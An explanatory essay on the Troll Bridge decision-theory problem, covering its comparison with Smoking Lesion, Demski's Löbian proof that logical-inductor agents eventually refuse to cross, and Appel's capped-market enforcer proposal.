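Smoking Lesion is a standard problem for evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action with the highest conditional expectation. In the problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer.

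Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 80% of these people smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, which has a utility of −100, and smoking has a utility of 1. Since 80% of smokers have the lesion, the conditional expectation of smoking is 1 − 80 = −79. Only 20% of non-smokers have it, so the conditional expectation of not smoking is −20, and under evidential decision theory one should not smoke. Yet people with the lesion get −99 if they smoke and −100 if they don't, while people without it get 1 and 0, so everyone is better off smoking. Most people conclude that evidential decision theory is wrong to treat smoking as if it caused cancer, when it is only a symptom of the lesion.

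Demski finds the same pattern in Troll Bridge. Inconsistency, an internal defect, would make the agent cross and make the troll blow up the bridge. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of the defect. The proof-based agent doesn't use probabilities, but it also evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows, as if it had observed the action, and working out what follows. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally dissatisfied with how the original smoking lesion problem is set up.

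Troll Bridge differs from Smoking Lesion because the agent can avoid the explosion by not crossing. The lesion does its harm whether or not the person smokes, so smoking is better by 1 with or without the lesion. In Troll Bridge, even an agent that treats consistency as beyond its control should cross only if its probability for Con(PA) is above 0.5. The analogy therefore supports ignoring what crossing would reveal about PA, but it doesn't show that every agent should cross. Demski's version with a loss of a millionth of a point is closer to Smoking Lesion, because almost any confidence in PA is then enough to justify crossing.

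### The chess example

Demski also compared the agent to a chess player who sees that they could force checkmate in four moves by putting their queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that poor players would bungle the checkmate, so they expect to bungle it too and reject a winning move. Demski argued that one should work out the consequences of a move before judging whether it is foolish.

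One reader objected that if the player only has evidence that the move wins, the rule of thumb that queen sacrifices usually fail is a good reason for caution. The reader added that if a player's skill varies from day to day, a few bad moves are a reason to avoid lines that need precise play, and asked why a player shouldn't take this into account in advance.

The reader then described a chess player in whom three inner voters of unknown strength choose the moves. Timmy likes moving big pieces, Johnny plays good chess, and Spike wants to win given how the other two behave. Moves A and B both lead to a gambit that would win 80% of the time if Johnny played alone, while C would win 75% of the time. Timmy would ruin the gambit. He gives A no support, B a fifth of his full support, and C his full support. Spike supports A and opposes B, so B can beat A only if Timmy is strong, in which case the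 gambit will probably fail. Spike therefore has to consider what the choice of a move would reveal about the player who has to make the later moves, which is the kind of inference Demski had criticised.

Demski conceded that it makes perfect sense to expect bad moves after a move that looks foolish, and that this expectation is not an example of the mistake in Troll Bridge, if there is one. He added that if the two cases are as similar as he had suggested, the reasoning in Troll Bridge makes sense too.

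Demski maintained that the inference from a bad move to later bad moves fails when it is the only reason the first move looks bad. A player might think a move is bad because bad moves would follow, and expect bad moves to follow because the move is bad. Demski admitted that he had no natural example of a game that would lead to this circular reasoning.

Whether Troll Bridge is such a case depends on the agent. Demski could see himself deciding that the proof-based agent's reasoning is sane. That agent can't know that crossing is safe, and it takes risks only if something is wrong with it, so it has an independent reason to distrust a crossing. The shorter argument for X supports this view, because it doesn't use the assumption that PA proves crossing is bad. The agent with probabilities has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. Demski calls its reasoning "absolutely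 circular".

The Löbian proof is valid, but the relation between the proof and the agent is circular. PA can prove X because the agent would refuse to cross if it had a proof of X. If the agent were willing to cross despite such a proof, it could cross safely, and X would be false. The chess player's rule of thumb isn't circular in this way, since poor players bungle checkmates whatever this player believes. The charge of circularity therefore still applies, but only to the agent with probabilities.

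### Is the problem a paradox?

Archimedes, a reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, suspected that Troll Bridge resembles Russell's paradox and is not well posed. Archimedes argued that if PA is consistent, the agent can't prove, assuming it has crossed, that crossing gives −10, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If PA is inconsistent, mathematics is in ruins and the agent shouldn't cross, but Archimedes thought we could ignore this case because PA is very probably consistent.

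Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Such a set would contain itself if and only if it didn't, so it can't exist. Troll Bridge has no such contradiction, because each case has a complete description that fits the rules. The five-line agent stays and gets 0 if PA is consistent, and crosses and gets −10 if PA is inconsistent.

The argument about Löb's theorem also fails. A proof can start from any supposition, even a false one, as long as its conclusion keeps the supposition as a condition. A consistent PA can prove "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", provided it doesn't also prove that the agent crosses.

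The proof depends on the troll's behavior as well as on the fact that everything follows from a contradiction. If it needed only that fact, it should work equally well with 1 = 2 in place of "U = −10". Suppose that PA proves "if the agent crosses, 1 = 2", and that the agent crosses. As before, PA is inconsistent, so PA proves 1 = 2. But Löb's theorem also requires PA to get from the provability of 1 = 2 to 1 = 2 itself, which PA can't do. In Troll Bridge, PA can take the corresponding step because the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent, which makes the payoff actually −10.

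Archimedes's last point, that PA is very probably consistent, is a reason to cross, not to dismiss the problem. Demski makes the same complaint about the agent that uses probabilities.

### Is it unfair, or too hard?

The troll punishes agents that cross "for a dumb reason". Demski defines "dumb" differently depending on the theory he is criticising, and picks a fault that the theory's supporters would recognise. For example, someone who thinks that agents should act on proofs can hardly deny that an inconsistent proof system is a fault.

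A reader instead proposed a general definition, under which an agent crosses for a bad reason if it crosses despite having a proof that crossing is bad. The reader argued that nearly every agent would then fail, however it evaluated actions. Demski replied that this begs the question, because it assumes that agents ought to evaluate actions by what they can prove and then penalizes those that don't.

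He is more inclined to call Troll Bridge too hard than to call the agent's expectation reasonable. If it is too hard, we have to accept that agents are vulnerable to this kind of reasoning. All his examples rely on some version of the chicken rule, which agents need as protection against spurious proofs like the one in the 5-and-10 problem. Without the rule, agents would be vulnerable to those proofs, which he considers much more common than problems like Troll Bridge.

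But an agent's failure on a hard problem can still reveal a fault in the theory it follows. Demski doesn't claim that such situations are common. He uses outlandish examples because it is difficult to work out what a theory recommends in complicated real situations.

### Two tests for a real Troll Bridge

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, from 2021, Demski gives two tests that separate Troll Bridge from problems that are merely unfair:

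- The refusal must be inevitable, whatever the agent's starting beliefs.
- There must still be a sense that the agent has a way out, if only it would take it.

An agent could learn from rewards without doing any logical reasoning. It keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the higher estimate, and sometimes explores by acting at random. The troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while exploring.

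If the agent's first estimate for crossing is −5, against 0 for staying, it crosses only when exploring. Every crossing then yields −10, and the agent never learns that a deliberate crossing would be safe. If its first estimate is +5, it crosses deliberately from the start and gets 10 each time. Suppose it explores on 10% of rounds and crosses on half of those. It then crosses deliberately on 90% of rounds and by exploration on 5%, so its average payoff per crossing is (0.90 × 10 − 0.05 × 10) / 0.95, or about 8.9. It keeps crossing unless a few early explosions lower its estimate below 0.

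This case fails the first test because the result depends on where the agent starts. Demski thinks the case shows a real weakness of exploration when the environment can detect exploration, but a less severe weakness than the one Troll Bridge shows.

The troll can make failure certain by also punishing every crossing that isn't backed by a record of successful crossings. It then punishes agents that start out pessimistic for exploring, and agents that start out optimistic for crossing without evidence. No agent can build the record, because the first success would require one. Refusal is then inevitable, but the second test fails because no agent can cross safely. An agent that learns to stay away is behaving sensibly.

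The original problem passes the first test, because the agent with probabilities refuses however confident it is in PA. Whether it passes the second is harder to judge. Demski relies on a strong intuition that the agent "could just cross, and all would be well". A defender of the five-line agent can reject this, because if an agent with exactly that code crossed, PA would be inconsistent and crossing would go badly. The intuition is easier to defend if "a way out" means that some other program could collect the 10. The program that always crosses collects it under the original troll, but no program can if the troll punishes everyone.

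## A logical inductor facing the bridge repeatedly

The proof for an agent that uses probabilities assumes logical omniscience and a single bridge. A logical inductor isn't omniscient, and its guarantees concern only the long run, so a fair test gives it a new bridge every day and thousands of chances to learn that crossing is safe.

### The agent and the troll

On round n, the logical-induction agent runs its inductor up to day n and uses that day's prices to compute a conditional expectation for each action. It usually takes the action with the higher expectation. On a small share of rounds it explores, picking an action without regard to the expectations.

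Without exploration, bad prices may persist forever. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gives the 5-and-10 problem to an agent that doesn't explore, and argues that with some inductors it won't settle on the 10. Traders influence the expectation for taking the 10 through conditional contracts, which are void if the agent takes the 5. A trader who wrongly bets that the 10 brings disaster therefore loses nothing while the agent keeps taking the 5. A comment on the essay adds that the agent must actually take the 10 now and then, and that it isn't enough for market prices to predict that it will. The chicken rule, by contrast, protects a proof-based agent even if the agent never has to act on it.

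Exploration also has to be hard to predict, or traders would treat exploratory days as a separate case. The agent can use a sentence that, like the earlier one, refers to its own price, and is true exactly when that price is below 0.02. The price settles near 0.02, and the sentence is true on about 2% of days. The agent explores on those days and uses a similar sentence with a threshold of 0.50 to choose its action.

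The troll now blows up the bridge when the agent crosses because it is exploring. *Troll Bridge* justifies this by a chain of rules, each a close relative of the one before:

- Take an action if you prove that you won't take it.
- Take an action if you give it probability 0.
- Take an action if you give it a probability below some small number ε.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

An agent that crosses under any of these rules does so for a reason other than crossing being a good idea. The agent still gets 0 for staying, −10 for crossing while exploring, and +10 for any other crossing.

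This change makes the probability of Con(PA) much less important. Let q be the agent's probability that it is exploring, given that it crosses. Then crossing is worth

10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 10 − 20q,

which is positive if q is below 0.5. Con(PA) doesn't appear in the formula, so two inductors whose prices for it converge to 0.9 and 0.1 can agree completely about the bridge. And whereas PA never settles Con(PA), it does settle what the agent does on each round and whether it was exploring, since both follow from a finite computation. The market therefore gets a track record.

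In *Troll Bridge*, the troll facing an exploring agent also blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. But if the agent observes its payoffs, it learns from a single +10 that PA is consistent.

### Refusal that confirms itself

Suppose two agents each play 1,000 rounds and explore on 2% of them, crossing on half of those exploration rounds. On the other rounds, one agent always crosses and the other always stays.

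| | Habitual crosser | Habitual refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate crossings | 980, at +10 | 0 |
| Exploratory crossings | 10, at −10 | 10, at −10 |
| Rounds without crossing | 10, at 0 | 990, at 0 |
| Average payoff per crossing | about +9.8 | −10 |
| Total payoff | 9,700 | −100 |

Both agents can have accurate conditional expectations. The crosser expects about +9.8 from crossing and gets it. The refuser expects −10, and the bridge explodes every time it crosses. A trader who thinks crossing is safe can buy conditional contracts in the refuser's market, but 990 of them are void and the other 10 lose. In the crosser's market, a trader who bets on explosions wins 10 times and loses 980 times. So once either habit is established, traders who bet in its favour make money and those who bet against it lose money.

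The refuser is right about the troll too. PA proves from the rules that a deliberate crossing yields +10, and the refuser may be certain of this. It also correctly believes that it crosses only when exploring, so its q is 1.

The agent refuses to cross only if the market assigns a very low probability to a deliberate crossing. Let r be that probability on rounds without exploration. The chance of a safe crossing is then 0.98r, and the chance of an explosion is 0.01, so crossing is worth more than staying once r exceeds about 1%. But after a long run of refusals, there is no reason for a logical inductor to assign even that small a probability.

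Whether the agent settles into crossing or refusing depends on the inductor's early prices, and so partly on the arbitrary weights of its traders. This failure therefore resembles that of the reward-averaging learner described earlier, and it does not meet Demski's requirement that refusal be inevitable whatever the starting beliefs. An inductor that initially favours crossing would seem safe.

### The proof that stops a successful crosser

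Demski (2017) argues in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that even this agent eventually stops crossing. He credits the main ideas to Eisenstat. He uses payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 instead of −10, 0 and +10, but the problem is the same because each of his payoffs is 5 more than half the corresponding one.

Let C_n be "the agent crosses on round n", and let X_n be "C_n → U_n = −10", where U_n is the payoff on that round. Let □_n X_n mean that the deductive process has listed X_n by day n. Demski's sketch covers a more general agent, but for this one it runs as follows:

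1. Suppose □_n X_n.
2. Suppose also C_n.
3. The agent crosses only if it is exploring or if crossing has the higher conditional expectation.
4. By line 1, the market has a proof that crossing gives −10. If n is large enough, its prices reflect this, and crossing has the lower expectation.
5. So the agent is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge, and U_n = −10.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that X_n holds.
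7. Lines 1 to 6 show that □_n X_n → X_n, for every large enough n.
8. By a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches, PA proves X_n for every large enough n.
9. The market then has these proofs in time, so the agent stays on every later round unless it is exploring.

The theorem in line 8 is consistent with the agent's experience. If the agent deliberately crossed on round 500 and got +10, then X_500 is false, and PA, if sound, doesn't prove it. The theorem applies only from some later round onward. *Troll Bridge* calls this result even more frustrating than the earlier ones, because the agent may cross successfully for a long time, apparently learning that crossing is safe, until it finds the proof and stops.

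From then on, the agent is also a habitual refuser. It crosses only when exploring, and each explosion agrees with what it has proved.

The argument is only a sketch, and Demski says he hasn't checked it in detail. *Troll Bridge*, published two years later, gives a proof for a logically omniscient agent that explores. If PA proves that crossing gives −10, this agent's expectations are exactly −10 for crossing and 0 for not crossing, so it crosses only by exploring or by the chicken rule, and either one sets off the troll. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof for the logical-induction agent, saying only that this case is more complicated. Demski said in the comments that he would try to add the proof, but he hasn't, and no full proof seems to have appeared elsewhere.

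### Do the prices react in time?

Line 4 is the most doubtful step because it requires prices on day n to respond to a proof that may have arrived that same day. The provability induction theorem of Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, since it covers sequences in which PA proves every sentence, and line 1 assumes only a proof of a single X_n.

A different trader gets closer by buying a share in X_n whenever the process has listed X_n by day n and the price is below $0.99. Each purchase earns at least a cent without risk, so the trader would exploit the market if it had infinitely many of these opportunities. The price on day n can therefore be below $0.99 for only finitely many of the X_n listed by then.

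But the trader has to detect that X_n is on the list. In the standard example, that means searching through proofs of up to n characters. The number of candidates grows exponentially with n, so a polynomial-time trader can't check them all. Demski's sketch assumes an inductor that withstands exponential-time traders, which have enough time for the search. Another option is to keep the usual polynomial-time traders and choose a deductive process that releases theorems slowly enough for them to process.

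### Do they react strongly enough?

A high price for X_n doesn't by itself make crossing look bad. X_n is a conditional, so it is true whenever the agent stays. Suppose the market gives crossing a probability of 1% and X_n a price of $0.99. The remaining $0.01 is the probability that the agent crosses and does not get −10. That could account for the entire 1% probability of crossing, in which case the expected utility conditional on crossing is +10.

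The price of X_n must be above $0.995 to make the expectation negative whatever the other prices are. At $0.999, safe crossings account for at most a tenth of the probability of crossing, so the expectation is −8 or less. The rarer crossing is, the closer the price of X_n must be to $1.

A fixed rate of exploration helps the proof. If the agent crosses by exploration on 1% of rounds, the market's probability of crossing can't stay far below 1% in the long run, so the prices of proved sentences only need to be within a fixed margin of $1, such as half a cent. If the designer lets exploration fade away to avoid the losses it causes, the requirement gets stricter every day, because those prices must approach $1 faster than the exploration rate approaches 0.

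### Can PA prove that they do?

Löb's theorem needs PA to *prove* line 7, so it isn't enough that the market in fact reacts in time. This raises two difficulties.

One problem is the phrase "large enough". No program can compute in general how long a logical inductor takes to become reliable. The trader who buys X_n below $0.99 shows only that the price is that low finitely many times, not when the last time occurs. Demski suggests that the inductor can tell whether n is large enough by checking whether its beliefs about such matters are close to consistent, but he doesn't work out how that check would fit into the proof. The standard algorithm may not need the check, because its budget rule lets a trader place such a large order on a proved sentence that we can calculate a day after which the price must respond at once.

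The other difficulty is that the inductor's guarantees assume that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. If PA were inconsistent, the process would eventually rule out every world, and nothing would constrain the prices. The agent might then cross deliberately, and the troll in Demski's sketch would let it pass. PA can't exclude this case, so it can't prove line 7 as it stands.

The troll in *Troll Bridge* closes the gap if the deductive process lists only theorems of PA. That troll also blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent, so X_n holds in the troublesome case too. The gap reopens if the process also lists observed payoffs. The first payoff of +10 implies Con(PA), so the agent then reasons with a theory stronger than PA, and an inconsistency in the stronger theory alone wouldn't make the troll blow up the bridge.

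### Löb's theorem for limited searches

Line 8 stands on firmer ground. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem in which the length of the proofs depends on a number k. Let p(k) be a statement about k, and let f be a computable function that sets the maximum length. The theorem is that if PA proves, for every k,

"if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)",

then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for every k above k̂. It is enough for PA to prove the condition from some definite k onwards.

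The function f has to grow fast enough for the search to find the necessary proofs. Critch's argument builds a self-referential sentence for each k, as in the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, and gives one general proof that covers them all. Applying this proof to a particular k requires writing k down, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. PA also has to prove that the resulting proof exists, which takes more characters. Critch expects that for practical proof systems the extra length is at most proportional to the original length. In that case, f(k) only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of log₂ k.

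The logical-induction agent easily meets this condition. By day n, its process has searched proofs of up to n characters, and log₂ n is only about 20 when n is a million.

Critch's main application is a version of FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. For large k, two copies of this program cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other and one would expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and every one of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. So it would be a mistake to reject the bridge proof merely because a limited agent seems unlikely to find such an argument about itself.

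### Choosing a policy from an earlier market

If the agent's problem is that it knows the proof, one might have it decide before it finds the proof. Demski's essay is mainly about such an agent. On round n, the agent uses the prices from a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the prices of day n as input and outputs an action. Demski's example is f(n) = log n. With logarithms to base 2, rounded down, the agent chooses its policy for rounds 1,024 to 2,047 from the prices of day 10.

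This method does solve some other problems, such as counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor computes a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 in the odd case. An agent that already knows the digit is odd sees no reason to pay. If the market can't yet compute the digit, its prices give each case a probability of about 1/2, so the policy of paying has the higher expected payoff. A slower-growing f extends this to digits that are easier to compute, but the agent then relies on cruder prices.

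Demski argues that Troll Bridge does not offer the same trade-off, because any f that keeps growing, however slowly, eventually reaches the day on which the market has the proof. If that is day 50 and f(n) is log₂ n, the agent can keep crossing until round 2^50, which is about 1.1 quadrillion. But such a slow f also makes the agent's choices very uninformed. On round 1,000,000, it would still be choosing its policy from the prices of day 19.

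Critch's condition appears to be a problem for this example, since log₂ n doesn't outgrow every multiple of log₂ n. A proof of X_n has to mention n, and just writing n in binary takes about as many characters as the whole search allows. Demski's agent avoids this problem because its early market estimates what a policy would earn on an unspecified round x for which f(x) = m, where m is the current day, rather than on round n by name.

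We can restate the argument in the same way, letting Y_m be the statement "on every round x with f(x) = m, crossing gives −10". Y_m mentions only m, which takes about log₂ m digits to write, while the search on day m covers m characters. So Critch's condition holds however slowly f grows, which supports Demski's claim.

The sketch is less convincing about which policy the early market's prices would favor. Once the market accepts Y_m, always crossing is worth −10 and always staying is worth 0. But a policy that crosses only in rare circumstances might be worth −0.001, and a small error in the prices could make it look better than always staying. If the agent chose that policy and then crossed, it would be crossing without exploring, and Y_m would be false. A complete proof would have to rule this out or limit the agent to simpler policies.

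One reader suggested using an even earlier market, that of day f(f(n)), to decide how to use the market of day f(n). Another replied that extra layers don't remove the trade-off between knowing too little and knowing too much. They wouldn't help at the bridge either, because f(f(n)) also grows without limit.

### A trader with most of the money

Paul Christiano commented that he didn't believe the argument, though he hadn't thought it through carefully. He warned that both "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem need great care. As a test, he proposed considering what happens when a trader that starts with 90% of the wealth in the market tries to get the agent to cross.

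At first the trader makes money. It bets that crossing will turn out well, the agent crosses, and the trader profits on every deliberate crossing and loses on the few exploratory ones. Now suppose that a proof of X_n appears when the trader has $90 and all the other traders together can order only 10 shares of X_n a day. By selling them those shares at $0.40, the trader can hold the price there, so that crossing still looks good. Since X_n is now true in every surviving world, the trader loses $0.60 on each share, or $6 a day, and could keep selling for 15 days.

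Even one day would defeat the argument. The agent would cross deliberately that day and get +10, so X_n would be false, and PA, if sound, would never have proved it. The trader would then never have to spend the $90, because there would be no proof to resist. Whether the Löbian proof goes through therefore depends on whether a rich trader *could* resist it.

Demski replied that in a version of logical induction where the price jumps to 1 as soon as a proof arrives, the rich trader is eliminated immediately, however much money it has. Line 4 then holds. He would be surprised if a market that merely moves quickly towards 1 behaved very differently, but he accepted that the distinction might block the proof and said someone should check it more thoroughly. *passing troll bridge* took up Christiano's doubt two months later. It agrees that an agent using the jumping version probably eventually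 refuses to cross, and finds that the budget rule in the standard algorithm may have the same effect.

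## Limiting the size of bets so that the agent crosses

Christiano's rich trader can keep the agent crossing only if it can hold the price on the day a proof against crossing appears. In *passing troll bridge*, published in February 2018 under the pen name Diffractor, Alexander Appel examines whether it can. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, makes clear that Diffractor is Appel. He finds that the standard algorithm's budget rule works against the rich trader, and he proposes a different rule under which the trader seems to succeed.

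His payoffs are 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion, which are the earlier payoffs of 10, 0 and −10 rescaled. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses while exploring, so the explosion doesn't depend on whether PA is consistent. As before, X_n is the claim that if the agent crosses on round n, the bridge explodes.

### How a proof defeats the rich trader

Under the standard budget rule, even a trader with one dollar can buy any number of shares in X_n once the deductive process has listed it. The rich trader, who sells X_n to keep crossing attractive, loses money on every share, so the rule shrinks its orders. The buyers therefore outweigh the rich trader, and the agent does not cross unless it is exploring.

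The budget rule therefore ensures that if the process lists X_n in time, X_n is true. This is the step from □X to X that every Löbian proof needs.

Appel thinks the loophole also defeats Garrabrant's argument that some inductors never settle on the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem. That argument relies on traders who bet that taking the $10 brings disaster, for example that wolves will maul the agent. But if the process lists a proof that taking the $10 brings $10 and no wolves, a small trader can buy an enormous number of shares in that sentence, and the agent takes the $10. Appel strongly suspects that any given logical inductor could settle on either bill, depending on the order of proofs.

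Appel concludes that the standard algorithm *can* lead to refusal in Troll Bridge, not that it must. For refusal to be guaranteed, PA would still have to prove that the price responds on every late enough round, and an efficient trader would have to notice the proof in time. Appel doesn't show either.

The loophole also makes it hard to prove that the agent will cross. To show that the rich trader always succeeds, one has to consider the case where a proof of X_n appears, and under the standard rule the trader loses its influence at that moment.

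### A cap on the number of shares

Appel's change concerns how the algorithm shrinks an order. Take a copy of a trader and the surviving world that is worst for it. The two rules multiply the order by different factors:

- Standard rule: the money left divided by the possible loss, or 1 if that is smaller.
- Appel's rule: the money left divided by the number of shares in the order, or 1 if that is smaller.

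Under Appel's rule, a copy with $6 left can trade at most 6 shares a day, whether or not anyone has proved the sentence. No share can lose more than $1, so the copy can lose at most $6 on a day's trades.

In the earlier example with Low, High and Wait, the price of X jumped from $0.50 to $1 on day 4 because Wait could order 40 shares on a $6 budget. Under the cap, Wait could order only 6 shares, and the price on day 4 would be $0.60. Wait would make money at that price and could order more the next day, while Low would lose money and have to sell less. The price would rise to $0.76 on day 5 and above $0.99 on day 6, so it would still come to reflect the proof, but over a few days.

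### The enforcer

Appel's market uses the combined trader from the standard algorithm, with the cap applied to all its copies. It adds a single trader, the enforcer, to make crossing look better than staying. The algorithm sets prices by the same search as before.

The enforcer acts on the prices that make up the agent's expectation. To estimate a payoff U between 0 and 1, a logical inductor on day n averages the prices of n sentences about how large U is. On day 4, the sentences are U > 0, U > 1/4, U > 1/2 and U > 3/4. If U is 0.5, the first two are true and the last two are false, so pricing true sentences at 1 and false ones at 0 gives an average of 0.5.

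For each sentence, the enforcer buys contracts that are void if the agent stays. If the agent crosses, a contract bought at price p pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the sentence is "U > 1/4", for example, the enforcer can build the contract from ordinary shares by buying one share in "the agent crosses and U > 1/4" and selling p shares in "the agent crosses".

The enforcer buys nothing while p is at least 0.51. Below that, its order grows steadily until it commits its whole budget at 0.505. At 0.508, it places 40% of its largest order. So unless the enforcer reaches its trading limit, these prices all stay above 0.505, and so does the expected payoff of crossing.

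The market's expectation for staying also converges to 0.5, and from some day on it remains within 0.005 of that. The enforcer begins trading only then. From that day, the market's expectation for crossing is always higher than for staying, so the agent crosses whenever it isn't exploring.

To stop this, the combined trader would have to sell more than the enforcer can buy. Let G be the enforcer's profit so far, which is negative if it has lost money, and suppose that no bets are still open. Appel shows that the combined trader can trade at most 7 − G shares in a day. (The 7 comes from rough bounds: the weighted budgets of the copies total $2, which enters the calculation three times, and the error in the search for prices adds at most $1.) An enforcer that starts with $100 can trade up to 100 + G shares, so the combined trader can't match it until the enforcer has lost $46.50.

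If the process listed X_n on a round without exploration, the enforcer's contracts for that round could no longer pay out, so other traders would want to sell the enforcer as many as possible. The standard rule would let them sell any number, but the cap would limit them to a few, and the enforcer could buy them all without letting the price fall to 0.505. The agent would then cross safely, and X_n would be false. So if the process lists only true sentences, it never lists X_n on a round without exploration.

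The agent would in effect ignore a proof that crossing is bad, so no such proof exists. Demski had expected a market that moves quickly towards 1 to behave much like one that jumps there. If Appel's argument is right, the difference can determine whether the agent crosses.

### Why the enforcer's opponents lose

Anyone who sells to the enforcer is betting at nearly even odds that the bridge will explode. While the enforcer controls the price, the bridge explodes only when the agent explores by crossing. Let ε be the exploration rate, with half of the exploratory rounds spent crossing. Appel's lower bound for the enforcer's average gain per contract is

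0.495 × (1 − ε) − 0.51 × ε/2.

If ε is 1%, this is 0.49005 − 0.00255 = 0.4875, so the enforcer gains almost 49 cents per contract and the seller loses as much. The bound is slightly too high, because it combines the profit on a contract bought at 50.5 cents with the loss on one bought at 51 cents. A contract bought at 51 cents gains about 48.3 cents on average. The difference doesn't matter, because the enforcer would profit on average at any exploration rate below about 65%.

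The enforcer makes this profit only if someone sells to it. If the other traders already keep the price of crossing above 0.51, the enforcer does nothing and the agent crosses anyway.

### What the result depends on

A positive average gain doesn't rule out a run of bad luck in which the enforcer loses its advantage. Appel relies on "gambler's ruin", a family of results about players who keep making unfavourable bets and eventually go broke. He says he isn't sure which result he needs, but he is extremely confident that a player with the odds against them will very probably never catch up with a sufficiently richer opponent.

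In the simplest case, where exploration is truly random and the market sees each payoff at once, a short calculation supports him. The enforcer can never be more than $3 ahead, for the same reason that Booster couldn't in the earlier example. Let r be the probability that it ever falls $46.50 behind, and suppose we stop the game if it does. Its average result is then at most 3 × (1 − r) − 46.5 × r. This can't be negative, because every bet it makes is favourable on average. So r is at most 3/49.5, or about 6%. With a starting budget of $1,000, the bound is about 0.6%, and a large enough budget makes it as small as we like.

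But a fixed computation, not chance, determines when the agent explores, so for any particular program the enforcer either keeps control or loses it. The calculation is a good guide only if the other traders can't predict when the agent will explore. If they could, they would sell to the enforcer on exactly those rounds.

The market must also learn about safe crossings and explosions without favouring either. Suppose the process lists every explosion immediately but waits years to list most safe crossings. The enforcer's losing bets then settle at once, while its winning bets stay open. The budget rule counts an open bet at its worst possible value, so the enforcer could be unable to trade even if 99% of its bets are winners. Appel assumes that the proofs arrive in an order that doesn't favour explosions. Letting the agent observe its payoff right after each round would be enough to ensure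 this. To keep the argument simple, he also assumes that the market is completely uncertain about each payoff until then.

Another gap is when the enforcer should start. It has to start after the expectation for staying has settled near 0.5 for good. Appel says that such a day exists but not how to find it, and later prices depend partly on the enforcer's own trades. A complete proof would have to show that the expectation for staying remains near 0.5 once the enforcer starts.

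The most important condition is that the designer gives the market the right traders. An enforcer could just as well hold the price of crossing below 0.495. The agent would then habitually refuse, and this enforcer would never lose a bet. The cap therefore lets a rich enough trader keep the agent in either habit, crossing or refusing. Demski's first test for a real Troll Bridge was that the agent must refuse whatever its starting beliefs, and that is no longer true here. But the agent crosses because its designer already knew that it should and chose the traders accordingly.

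A larger budget protects the enforcer against bad luck, but if the designer is wrong, the agent makes more bad crossings before the error is corrected. Suppose the troll blew up the bridge on every crossing. The combined trader could sell 7 contracts on the first round and, as its winnings grew, about 50% more on each later round than on the one before. An enforcer with $100 would still make the agent cross at least five times before the others could outbid it, and an enforcer with $1,000 would make it cross at least eleven times.

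### The market is no longer a logical inductor

The cap lets the prices of proved sentences approach $1 too slowly for the logical induction criterion. Suppose that on each day n the market sells an already proved sentence for 1/n² dollars less than $1. A trader who buys one share a day makes less than $1.65 in total, however long it trades, but a trader who buys n² shares on day n makes a dollar every day without risk. An efficient program can place these larger orders, so the market fails the criterion.

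The capped market is secure only against traders whose orders never exceed the least money they might have by more than some fixed amount. The trader in the example breaks this limit because its orders grow like n² while its profits grow only like n. A trader that stays within the limit can't make unlimited profits from a gap of 1/n², though it could from a gap of 1/n.

Appel claims that this weaker security is enough to prove every theorem in the original paper. Almost all the traders in the paper's proofs already keep their orders small because they avoid unlimited debt. Most of the others can be rewritten to trade at most one share a day. For instance, the trader used to prove non-dogmatism buys single shares, so the limiting probability of Con(PA) would still lie strictly between 0 and 1.

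The claim is plausible for theorems about prices, though Appel only outlines the proofs. It can't be literally true of every theorem. For example, the conclusion of closure under conditioning is that certain conditional prices form a logical inductor. For a capped market, one could at most hope to show that those conditional prices have the same weaker security as the original prices.

### Is there a reason for the cap?

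In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes this kind of repair as reasoning logically "but with some looseness". He accepts that it can block the proof against crossing, but objects that the theory of belief gives no reason for the looseness. If shares in a sentence still sell for $0.60 after someone has proved it, anyone can buy them for a riskless profit of 40 cents each. By the usual principles, the agent should therefore raise the price to $1. Yet an agent that improves its beliefs in this way may then refuse to cross.

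At an exploration rate of 1%, an agent that crosses deliberately earns 992.5 over 1,000 rounds, while one that refuses earns 497.5. Demski sees this result as the problem with the cap, though it could also be taken as a defence, since the agent with worse beliefs earns almost twice as much. If the only reason to leave free profit unclaimed is that the agent does better at the bridge, then permitting this is an exception made to get the desired answer.

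Appel's cap isn't strictly an exception, because it applies to every sentence, not just those about bridges. One could also defend it independently, since proof checkers can have faults. A bet on a proved sentence is therefore never entirely safe, and a careful bettor wouldn't stake more than they could afford to lose.

But this defence doesn't fit the prices that the cap produces. If one proof in a thousand were faulty, a proved sentence should cost about $0.999. In the example, the price on day 4 was $0.60 because Wait had only $6, an amount unrelated to the proof's reliability. The enforcer's influence likewise depends on how much money its designer gave it.

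A reader who discussed Demski's objection suggested a different source of looseness. Even an agent built to respect proofs exactly can't be sure that it will, because something random could go wrong. It might then cross despite a proof of X, so it couldn't prove that □X implies X. An advantage of this reply is that the uncertainty is reasonable whether or not there is a bridge. However, the reply works only if the troll spares an agent that crosses by accident. A troll could easily treat an accident as another dumb reason for crossing, like exploration. Every crossing that followed a proof of X would then end in an explosion, and the Löbian step would hold again.

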